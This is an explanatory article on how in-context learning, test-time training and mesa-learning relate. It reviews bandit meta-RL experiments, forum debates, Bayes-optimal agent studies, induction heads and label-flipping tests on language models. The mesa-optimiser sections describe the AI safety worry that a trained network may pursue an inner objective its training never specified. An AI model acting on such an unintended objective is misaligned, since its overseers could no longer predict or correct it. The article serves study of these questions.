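# Mesa-learning, test-time training and in-context learning: how the terms relate and where they differ

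## What the three terms mean and how to compare them

In-context learning, test-time training and mesa-learning are terms for ways a machine learning system adapts to new input after its ordinary training has ended. In-context learning is an improvement in a model's predictions that comes from information in its input. Test-time training updates the model's parameters on the test input, before or while the model predicts, using a rule its designers chose. Mesa-learning is learning by an algorithm that ordinary training has produced inside the model and that runs while the parameters stay fixed. Authors do not always distinguish the terms, and some apply two of them to the same system. This is sometimes correct, because the terms overlap.

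### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training sets the network's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers used in that arithmetic. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and activations are the temporary numbers the network computes along the way. In ordinary use, the activations change with each input while the weights stay fixed.

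Training usually works by gradient descent. The designers pick a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A program then works out which small change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weights a little that way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight, w = 2, that multiplies its input by w. For an input of 3 it outputs 6, but the right answer is 9. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9, so one step at a learning rate of 0.05 raises w to 2.45 and the output to 7.35. Ordinary training repeats such steps over a very large dataset. We can call it "outer training" because some systems contain a second, faster learning process inside it.

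Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations for each of them, layer after layer. Its characteristic mechanism, attention, lets the computation at one token draw on the tokens before it. Every token yields a key and a value. A later token yields a query and receives a mixture of the earlier values, in which those with the best-matching keys count most. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the stored keys and values as a memory in the form of a list, which grows by one entry per token. The list consists of activations, so a transformer holds what it has taken from its prompt (the text a user puts in) in activations, not in its weights.

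Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. It has an outer loop, the slow training across tasks, and an inner loop, the quick adaptation to a single task.

### In-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave in-context learning its usual definition and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI transformer with 175 billion weights. At the time, researchers commonly adapted language models to a task by fine-tuning, which means further gradient descent on labelled examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt, as an instruction, some worked examples, or both. They called this zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot, depending on the number of examples. Few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 examples, because no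 more would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. In a simple example from the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt shows the model how to translate single words from Chinese into English.

Brown and colleagues describe all this as meta-learning. In the outer loop, the model picks up a broad set of skills by training on a huge amount of text. They call the inner loop, which happens within the forward pass on each sequence, in-context learning. They measured the model's behaviour. In one test, the model has to remove random symbols from a word, and its accuracy rises as the prompt includes more examples, most steeply in the largest models. The curves look like the learning curves of ordinary training, but the improvement comes from adding text to the prompt, without any gradient steps.

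In a footnote, they say they intend the term to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch as it reads or recognises a pattern from its training. This recognition is now often called task location. A model that only recognises patterns from training still does in-context learning under their definition.

Later papers have mostly kept to this usage. *Context Collapse* (2026) again describes learning from examples in the input "without undergoing any explicit parameter updates". *When Context Sticks* (2026) lists several accounts of how it works: learned gradient descent, implicit Bayesian inference, attention heads that match and retrieve earlier patterns (induction heads), and attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task (function vectors). People can argue about these accounts only because the term leaves the mechanism open. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization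 algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use the term more narrowly, adding the condition that nobody trained the model explicitly to learn from its context. But the same paper also discusses transformers that researchers did train explicitly for this, and calls the result a "forced" kind of in-context learning, so the condition does not seem to restrict the term much.

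### Test-time training

The term "test-time training" comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted classifiers that could handle pictures unlike those in their training set, such as blurred or noisy ones. A new picture has no label, so the program can't compute the usual loss on it, but it can train the network on a different task. It rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has the network predict the angle, using the rotation it applied as the label. Training on labels derived from the data itself is called self-supervised learning.

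The network has a shared stack of early layers, with weights θₑ, and two branches on top, one for the object and one for the angle. Outer training lowers the sum of both losses on labelled pictures. When a test picture x arrives, gradient descent lowers the angle loss on x alone,

min over θₑ of lₛ(x; θₛ, θₑ),

where lₛ is the angle loss and θₛ are the weights of the angle branch. The object branch, which has not changed, then makes its prediction from the altered early layers. In the standard version the program takes ten gradient steps, predicts, and throws the altered weights away, so that the next picture starts from the original ones. The online version is for a stream of pictures from the same or slowly changing conditions. It takes one step per picture and keeps the result.

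Training on a badly chosen exercise is still test-time training, even if it doesn't improve the prediction. For simple (convex and smooth) losses, Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough step on the exercise helps if the gradient of its loss is positively correlated with the gradient of the real task's loss, but this correlation isn't guaranteed. They also distinguish their method from online learning, an older field in which the learner receives the true answer after each prediction and corrects itself, because in test-time training the learner never receives the true answer.

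### Mesa-optimisers and mesa-learners

The prefix "mesa" comes from work on AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worried that a trained network might pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded. To make this worry precise, they defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies and the like) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, so its input-output behaviour can't settle the question. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search, although the human who designed it did.

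Gradient descent counts as an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion did well during training, and nobody writes it. The two objectives may therefore favour different behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced human brains that sometimes decide against having children.

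Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", translating the two words from Greek as "below" and "above". A meta-optimiser's task is to produce a good base optimiser, for example by tuning the settings of gradient descent. A mesa-optimiser appears inside a model because optimisation helps with the model's task, which can be anything. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Hubinger described mesa-optimisation as optimisation one level below where one was expecting it, instead of one level above. In practice, meta-learning can lead to either kind of optimiser. A researcher may train a network on many varied tasks in the hope that it will develop its own learning procedure. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought such experiments were the closest that existing research came to producing mesa-optimisers.

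"Mesa-learning" is a much rarer term, used mainly on online forums about AI alignment. In 2020, Abram Demski proposed that "mesa-learner" should mean a system that has learned a general-purpose learning algorithm, rather than just a very good conditional model. A conditional model predicts what comes next given what came before. A good one changes its predictions as evidence arrives, which can look just like learning from the outside. A general-purpose learning algorithm could exploit very general regularities, beyond the particular ones that outer training has built into the model. Demski grants that the boundary is fuzzy and illustrates the gradual transition with a series of increasingly irregular weather patterns.

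Machine-learning papers usually call much the same thing "mesa-optimisation". Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict synthetic sequences, and report finding a mechanism, spread over several layers, that uses gradient-based steps to fit a small model to the sequence so far. They call this mechanism a mesa-optimiser "to emphasize that it is acquired through training". *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term when a forward pass is equivalent to optimising an inner objective.

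This only partly fits the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, but a forward pass can be equivalent to optimisation without any explicit objective inside the network. In the simplest construction that von Oswald and colleagues give, a single attention layer computes the result of one gradient step on a squared error without computing the total error that the step reduces. Researchers also disagree about whether a mesa-optimiser has to search at all. Hubinger and colleagues feared an unknown objective, whereas in the later papers the objective is a plain prediction error and the question is how the model reduces it.

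### Behaviour, procedure, mechanism

The three terms describe different kinds of things, so their definitions don't compete. In-context learning is a behaviour, which researchers establish by comparing a model's predictions with and without the relevant material in the input. Test-time training is a procedure, which they can identify by reading the code. Mesa-learning is a mechanism, and scores and code are not enough to identify it, since a transformer's code looks the same whatever algorithm its weights implement. Researchers have to examine the activations, or devise tests that a model would fail if it had only learned a set of known tasks.

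One system can therefore earn two labels. GPT-3 with a dozen examples in its prompt shows in-context learning, and it may or may not also be a mesa-learner. The picture classifier with the rotation exercise does test-time training but, on the usual definition, not in-context learning, because its weights change (though some authors stretch the definition to include it). The title of *MesaNet* (2025) also includes "test-time training", so both terms are applied to one model. Sometimes a label's meaning shifts. Besides their trained transformers, von Oswald and colleagues present a "mesa-layer", which they designed to solve a least-squares problem at every token. They use the prefix for what a model acquires in training as opposed to what is inherent in it, so by their own definition the solver inside that layer is not a mesa-optimiser.

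### Four questions

Since the labels cannot be trusted to say what a system does, it helps to ask the same four things of each one:

1. What changes in response to the test input?
2. Who wrote the update rule, the designers or outer training?
3. What objective, if any, does the update lower?
4. How long does the change last?

As an example, suppose a mail provider gives every user the same spam filter, which then retrains on that user's mail. The filter assigns a weight to each word, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and files the message as spam if the sum passes a threshold. Whenever the user moves a message into or out of the spam folder, the filter updates its weights with one gradient step. After a florist moves a few orders out of the spam folder, the weight of "roses" is lower.

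Here the filter's weights change according to a rule its designers wrote. The update lowers the classification error on messages that this user has sorted, and the change lasts until later corrections undo it, perhaps for years. The filter therefore learns after deployment, but none of the three terms fits it. This is not mesa-learning, because outer training did not produce the rule, and it is not in-context learning in the usual sense, because the weights change. The filter learns from true labels after it has predicted, so this is online learning rather than test-time training as Sun and colleagues defined it for images.

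In test-time training, the filter takes a few gradient steps on each new message before classifying it. It blanks out some of the words, predicts them from the rest, and updates its weights to lower the prediction error. If the program restores the old weights afterwards, the update affects only that message. Otherwise it carries over to later ones.

Suppose instead that the provider replaces the filter with a language model, leaves its weights fixed, and puts twenty of the florist's sorted messages into the prompt. Only the activations change, and they last as long as the messages stay in the prompt. No designer specified how the twenty examples should affect the classification of the twenty-first message, so whatever rule the model follows came from outer training. If its classifications improve with the examples, that is in-context learning. The third question, whether the process lowers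 an error, is harder to answer. The forward pass may amount to fitting a small classifier to the twenty messages, which would lower an error, or the model may have recognised a kind of sorting that it already knew.

The first two questions can also be hard to answer. In the sequence layers that Sun and colleagues built in 2024, the memory is the weights of a small model, which gradient steps update as the text comes in. But outer training treats these weights as temporary state, like other activations. The update rule also has two sources, because the designers wrote the gradient step and outer training determined the details of the loss that the step reduces.

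## Agents that learn a task with frozen weights

Much of the argument about mesa-learning goes back to two papers from November 2016. Each describes an agent (a program that takes actions and receives rewards) that kept getting better at new problems after its designers had fixed its weights. A 2018 paper proposed that part of the brain works the same way. In 2020, that paper set off a dispute on an AI alignment forum over whether such agents had developed their own learning algorithms or were simply doing what any agent must do to perform well on these problems.

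### The bandit experiments

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions, and the training algorithm changes the agent's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

Both 2016 papers use a standard test problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. A player with 100 pulls has to divide them between finding out which arm is best and pulling the arm that looks best so far.

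Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave this problem to a recurrent network. Such a network reads its input one step at a time and carries a set of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁; w)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, sₜ is the hidden state and w are the weights. The experiment went as follows:

1. The program draws a payoff probability for each of two arms, anywhere between 0 and 1, and resets the hidden state.
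2. The network pulls an arm. Its next input consists of the arm it pulled, the reward it received and the number of the trial. This continues for 100 pulls, which make up one episode.
3. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. The next episode has new payoff probabilities. Training lasts 20,000 episodes.
4. The researchers set the learning rate to zero and test the network on 300 new bandits.

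Because the better arm changes from episode to episode, the weights can only store a way of finding out which one it is. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance.

They compared the network with three hand-designed bandit methods. Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's payoff, based on the evidence so far, and pulls the arm with the highest guess. UCB gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index values each arm by its likely payoff and by what a pull would reveal, and is optimal when play never ends and later rewards count for less. The network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show how the network performs when training goes well.

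*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reports much the same experiment with more arms, and includes the scores. The name refers to one RL algorithm producing another. The table gives the total reward for some of the paper's settings, averaged over 1,000 bandits. The greedy method always pulls the arm with the best average so far.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
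|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The trained network can slightly outperform the Gittins index in short games because Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index, and because the index is optimal for endless play, not for a fixed number of pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scores about 5% lower than Gittins. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate games played by the Gittins method, and it matched Gittins. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one RL had found.

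Some of the other tasks demand more than picking whatever has given the most reward so far. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent has eleven arms and only five pulls. Nine arms give a reward of 1, one gives 5, and the eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1. The agent can tell from the exact amount which arm gives 5. The eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4. The trained agent still pulled the eleventh arm once and then collected 5 on each of the remaining turns, which is the best strategy but also a very simple one.

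### From bandits to the brain

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) applied the idea to the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. On the standard account, the chemical messenger dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it expected, and this signal changes the strength of connections between neurons. Wang and colleagues proposed that this slow process serves as outer training for the prefrontal cortex, whose neural activity then carries out a second, faster kind of learning without further changes to the connections.

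As evidence for the theory, recurrent networks reproduced findings from animal and human experiments. In one of these, from the 1940s, Harlow had monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six choices, he replaced both objects with new ones. Experienced monkeys needed only one choice to learn which of the new objects hid the food. The best 14 of 50 networks also needed only one choice in a version that used pictures.

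In another task, payoffs were stable for a while and then changed rapidly. People adjust their estimates faster in the unstable periods, and the network, with its weights fixed, did the same. Wang and colleagues point out that its inner learning rate was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used in outer training. The comparison is loose, because the outer rate scales changes to weights, while the inner rate describes how quickly the network's choices respond to a surprise. They also found that about 37% of the network's units tracked how unstable the payoffs were.

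### The 2020 dispute

Adam Scholl described this work on the Alignment Forum, drawing on the 2018 paper and an interview with Matthew Botvinick, its senior author. He reported that learning algorithms had emerged spontaneously, and that this seemed to require only a system with memory, trained by RL on a series of similar tasks. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. If he was right, the worry that trained networks could have objectives of their own had become much less hypothetical.

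Rohin Shah answered that the result followed from elementary RL theory. The agent can't see the payoff probabilities, so any good policy for a bandit has to depend on the results of earlier pulls, and an RL algorithm that works will find such a policy. Shah compared this to an agent playing Pong, which has to look at where the ball is before it moves. He thought nobody who knew the theory should have been surprised, and it troubled him that so many readers had treated the result as important evidence. He accepted the word "learning", and thought it reasonable to describe the agent either as conditioning on its observations or as running a separate learning algorithm. But he objected to concluding that the network contained a search algorithm, for which he saw almost no evidence.

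Evan Hubinger agreed that none of it was new, and said that it wasn't evidence about the models' internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, in which Hubinger and his co-authors had called these experiments the closest to producing one. The two positions are compatible, because these networks may be the likeliest to contain a mesa-optimiser even if their scores can't show whether they do.

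The published scores support Hubinger here. Nevan Wichers had suggested that a crude rule might be enough, such as choosing the option with the best rewards over the last ten steps 90% of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Duan and colleagues tested a similar rule, which usually pulls the arm with the best average and sometimes pulls a random one. With ten arms and 100 pulls, that rule earned 77.4 and the network earned 83.5, so the network was probably doing something more sophisticated. But UCB1 earned 82.4 with a short formula that scores each arm from its record and picks the highest, without planning ahead or simulating future pulls. A high score therefore rules out some simple policies but doesn't show that the network searches in any richer sense.

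Scholl also pointed to tasks that seemed to require planning, including mazes and a two-stage choice in which the network behaved like a planner. Wang and colleagues had suspected in 2016 that their network behaved this way without planning, by representing the situation in a convenient way. Later experiments on other networks gave stronger evidence of search.

The participants also discussed why a network would develop an inner learning process when the outer algorithm already learns. Hubinger argued that the outer algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted, so if acting well requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. Another participant objected that an outer algorithm could update the weights after every pull, and he would still expect the network to learn internally. He suspected that gradient steps are a clumsy way to keep track of a bandit. The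 network needs something like a count of wins and losses for each arm, and activations can change to the new count at once, while weights change in small steps along the gradient.

### Demski's weather

Abram Demski took up the discussion in a post of his own. He asked why people saw inner optimisation in an RL agent that improved with frozen weights but not in GPT-3, which improved with examples in its prompt. Part of his answer was that mesa-learning and mesa-optimisation are different things. A good conditional model can adapt to what it observes without any inner agent or search. He illustrated this with a series of climates, each learned by a model whose weights are then frozen:

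- It is usually sunny, and rain always lasts exactly two days. The model predicts a second rainy day after the first. Nobody would call this learning.
- Rain can last longer, and a rainy day makes rain more likely tomorrow. After one rainy day the model gets better at predicting rain, which already looks a little like learning from a single example.
- The longer it has rained, the likelier it is to go on raining. Now the model's predictions of rain keep improving as it sees more rainy days, as they would on a learning curve.
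- The rules themselves drift. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes long spells of rain become more likely to end, and sometimes a pattern such as rain, rain, sun repeats. A model that predicts all this well has to adapt to so many situations that it starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm.

Demski thought that, at some level of complexity, outer training might more easily produce a general way of adapting than store every pattern separately. He would call the system a mesa-learner only if that happened. He suspected that task location might explain much of what GPT-3 did, and said he had no idea whether the bandit agents were mesa-learners. One commenter doubted that there was a boundary at all, comparing the difference to that between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice. Demski originally called the RL results significant evidence that mesa-optimisation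 was common, but later revised this to a small amount of evidence. Thinking the matter through had still made him more worried about misaligned inner objectives.

### A formula that improves with data

It helps to look at a case where we can see the whole mechanism. Suppose a program forecasts the chance of rain tomorrow as

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of days so far and k is how many of them were rainy. After 3 rainy days in 4, the forecast is 4/6, or 0.67. After 30 in 40, it is 31/42, or 0.74. If it really rains on three days out of four, the forecast has improved, though nobody has retrained anything and the formula is the same as on the first day.

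The same program can also be written as an update. Let x be 1 if the next day is rainy and 0 if it is sunny. Then

p ← p + (x − p) / (n + 3)

If the forecast is 0.67 after four days, a rainy fifth day raises it to 0.67 + 0.33/7 = 0.71, as the original formula does for 4 rainy days in 5. But this version looks like a textbook learning rule. It takes a gradient step on half the squared error, which moves the forecast in proportion to the error, and its learning rate shrinks as the data accumulate. In this case at least, Shah was right that "conditioning on observations" and "learning" are two descriptions of the same thing.

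By the usual definition, the formula learns in context if we treat the weather record as its input, because its predictions improve as the record grows while the formula stays fixed. If we call p a parameter, the update version is not test-time training but online learning, like the spam filter that retrains on its user's corrections. The formula isn't a mesa-optimiser, because it doesn't compare alternatives or represent an objective.

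Whether the formula counts as mesa-learning is harder to decide. If a person wrote it, outer training didn't produce it and the term doesn't apply. If a trained network had come to compute it, the answer would depend on whether the formula is general-purpose, and it plainly isn't. After forty days on which rain and sun strictly alternate, it forecasts 21/42, or 0.5, when anyone looking at the record would be nearly certain about tomorrow. A mesa-learner in Demski's sense should pick up the alternation.

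### Comparison with Bayes-optimal agents

Suppose each day is rainy with a fixed probability θ, independently of the other days, and θ was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, after k rainy days in n, the probability density of θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which has mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). No other predictor does better than this formula on average for this kind of weather. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it does as well as possible on average over a given range of tasks, starting from the correct probability of each task and using all the evidence it receives.

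*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether trained networks learn such solutions. It uses ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks for which the Bayes-optimal agent is known. One of them is the rain problem with coin flips instead of days. After training on sequences of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour. A network with access to only the last few steps performed much worse than the recurrent network, as expected if a good policy depends on the history.

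Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the recurrent network and the optimal agent. For the coin task, the optimal agent only has to store the counts of heads and tails. They trained a small additional network to translate the recurrent network's hidden state into the optimal agent's state. When the optimal agent continued from the translated state, its output was very nearly the same as the recurrent network's. The reverse translation worked less well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the recurrent network stores more than it needs, for example by distinguishing heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, which the optimal agent treats as the same.

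The match between states is weak evidence on its own. Even untrained networks often had states that translated well into the optimal agent's, probably because a large random network gives almost every history a distinct pattern of activations, from which the counts can be recovered. The agreement in outputs is stronger evidence because it shows that the trained network uses this information correctly.

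Shah's prediction holds up well here. Training pushed the networks towards the best policy for their tasks, and that policy depends on history. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise says that if RL²'s training fully converges, the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy with no further change to its weights. But the results also give Scholl's side some support. Mikulik and colleagues examined the networks' hidden states, which is the kind of evidence Hubinger had said was missing, and found a procedure that accumulates evidence. That procedure is closer to keeping counts than to searching, though. They also chose tasks simple enough to have known solutions, and they caution that in harder tasks training may not reach the optimal policy, or the network may be unable to represent it.

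The result also makes Demski's distinction look like a matter of degree. A Bayes-optimal agent is a very good conditional model of the tasks it was trained on. If those tasks are all coin flips, the model amounts to a formula for counting. If they include every sort of pattern, the model has to be able to discover patterns, and it is hard to say what a general-purpose learning algorithm would have that it lacks. By this measure the bandit agents are rather narrow. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on pairs of arms whose payoff probabilities always summed to 1, it learned to treat a loss on one arm as evidence in favor of the other. It did about as well as Gittins on these pairs, but on independent arms it did worse than a network trained on independent arms.

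### Answers to the four questions

In all these experiments, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change in response to the test input. The hidden state stores everything the agent has found out about its current task.

Outer training produced the update rule, but the designers helped make this possible by feeding the reward back in as an input, choosing the range of tasks, and deciding when to reset the hidden state. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that inner and outer learning can be separated only in theory here, because a single network does everything.

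It is less clear whether the inner process has an objective. Outer training maximises total reward, or minimises prediction error, over a whole episode. The inner process usually earns more reward as it goes on, but a network that has learned to count would improve in the same way, and nobody in the dispute produced evidence that the network represents more reward as a goal and compares actions against it.

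The changes last until the program resets the hidden state. Wang and colleagues reset it after each episode. Duan and colleagues keep it through several episodes of the same task and reset it when a new task begins, so an agent can explore a maze in the first episode and use what it found in the next.

These agents therefore do in-context learning, with rewards and actions in place of a written prompt, and they don't do test-time training. Outer training has given them a learning procedure, but in the simple bandit tasks that procedure is too specialised to be mesa-learning in Demski's sense.

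## Language models that follow examples in the prompt

Each bandit agent trained on a narrow range of problems. A language model trains on almost every kind of text, so outer training might give it a more general way of learning. But that text may also have included the prompt's task many times. When the model's answers improve with examples, it may have learned the task from them, or it may only have recognised a task it had already learned in training.

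### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. Brown and colleagues counted correct answers as they added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. These are some of its scores, in percent:

| Task | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word with rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
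| Unscramble all but the first and last two letters | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Read a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Add two four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |

The second measure needs no worked examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) takes the model's loss at the 500th token of a text and subtracts its loss at the 50th. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If that probability is 10% at the 50th token and 15% at the 500th, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.90 and the score is −0.40. A more negative score means the text in between improves the model's predictions more.

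The two measures can disagree. Late in a news story, the next word is easier to predict partly because names and phrases recur. A model that could only copy from earlier text would do well on the second measure but couldn't unscramble "criroptuon" into "corruption". A model can also learn from examples and still score low on the second measure. Five short examples may take up fewer than 50 tokens, so any gain from them already shows at the 50th token and isn't counted in the score. A strong model may also predict the 50th token so well that it has little room to improve. Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same score in models of very different sizes, whereas few-shot accuracy in the GPT-3 experiments rose steeply with size.

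### Induction heads

A transformer layer contains several parallel attention mechanisms, called heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for much of the improvement on the second measure. These heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they make the model more likely to predict B next.

This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Tarvin Road", and "Tarvin" later appears again (treating each word as one token):

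1. In an early layer, a head at each token copies information about the token before it. The activations at "Road" now record that "Tarvin" came before.
2. At the second "Tarvin", an induction head in a later layer sends out a query for tokens that followed "Tarvin". The key at "Road" matches.
3. The head copies "Road" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit works even if the training data never mentioned Tarvin Road, because it depends only on a match within the text. Outer training has produced a general but very simple rule that stores a new association after a single exposure.

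Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the in-context learning score also improves sharply. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads made the score much worse. For larger models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Some heads also match tokens that are similar rather than identical. Given worked examples, such a head might find the one most like the new question and copy its label. But copying can't fully explain the word puzzles, where the right answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

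### The objection to GPT-3

Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 seemed to learn the word puzzles from the prompt, because it could rarely solve them without examples and such artificial puzzles were unlikely to be in its training data, though the researchers couldn't be certain of that.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) objected to the arithmetic tests in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The prompt contained 50 correctly solved problems, but nobody who can add needs 50 examples of addition. The fiftieth could only rule out strange systems that look like addition almost all the time, such as one in which "52" means 37. Nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-3 must have learned arithmetic in training, and that the examples only helped it to "locate the task".

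The other hypothesis nostalgebraist considered was that GPT-3 has a general ability to work out formal systems from examples. It could then also learn "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something else. That ability would be remarkable in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had it. The scores on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, were consistent with this doubt, since the first example helped and later ones added little.

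Other results fit less well. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 65.5% with one example and 80.2% with the full set. If one example were enough to locate addition, the others should not have helped. Perhaps the model locates a task gradually. A text with 50 correct sums is more likely to be an answer key than a text with one, so it is stronger evidence that a correct answer comes next. An experiment with invented words impressed nostalgebraist more. The prompt said that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other and then went out for ice cream. Using a new word in a sentence is a familiar task, but GPT-3 could only have got this word's meaning from the prompt.

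### One prompt with three sets of labels

We can distinguish between the two explanations by changing the labels in a prompt. Suppose we show a model four dishes, each with a label, and then ask for the label of lemon tart.

| Dish | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple crumble | sweet | sweet | savoury |
| Onion soup | savoury | sweet | sweet |
| Fudge | sweet | savoury | savoury |
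| Roast lamb | savoury | savoury | sweet |
| Lemon tart | ? | ? | ? |

A model that only locates the task should answer "sweet" in all three cases. It uses the examples to identify the task (sorting dishes by taste) and the two words to answer with, but it learned that lemon tart is sweet in earlier training. A model that learns the task from the examples should answer "sweet" when the labels are true and "savoury" when they are flipped. When the labels are random, it should do no better than chance, because there is no rule to learn.

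True labels, which most tests of language models use, therefore can't distinguish the two. Flipped labels aren't decisive either. A model's training data may have included games where people give the opposite of the right answer, so the model could follow flipped labels by locating that task. A model that does learn from examples might also reasonably treat four flipped labels as mistakes and not follow them.

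Another variant replaces "sweet" and "savoury" with arbitrary symbols, say ◆ and ●. Nothing in the training data links lemon tart to ◆, so the model has to get the link from the prompt. But if it recognises that the dishes are either sweet or savoury, it only has to learn which symbol stands for which.

### What models do with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, including GPT-3, prompts containing examples with random labels, usually 16 per prompt. Accuracy, measured against the true labels, fell by only about 0 to 5 percentage points. They distinguished four things a model could take from the examples, according to The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*: which input goes with which label, what kind of text the inputs are, which labels are possible, and the format. The pairing of inputs with labels mattered surprisingly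 little, which looked like strong support for task location.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers. The largest models followed the flipped labels so often that their accuracy against the true labels fell below 50%, the level expected from guessing.

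Pan and colleagues (2023) tested three model families, using random labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary symbols to measure task learning. Even small models could recognise tasks, and this ability improved little with model size or more examples. Task learning improved with both. Together, the three studies suggested that small models recognise tasks and that large ones can also learn them.

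More recent results are less clear-cut. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports accuracy for prompts without demonstrations (worked examples) and for prompts with several mixtures of them. Each mixture is labelled with a percentage, which appears to be the share of demonstrations that are correct.

| Model | No demonstrations | 0% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 88.7 |
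| Llama-3.1 70B | 81.8 | 80.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.1 | 80.2 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 28.8 |

The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. Qwen2.5 7B gains 19 points from demonstrations that are all wrong, presumably because they still show the format and the possible answers. Qwen2.5 32B depends heavily on the labels but recovers to 85.2% once a quarter of them are right. If the wrong labels were a consistent reversal, a model that learned only from the prompt would follow them, since they are still the majority. The recovery looks more like a model returning to a task it had already learned. Gemma-4 2B does worse as more of the demonstrations are correct, which neither explanation predicts.

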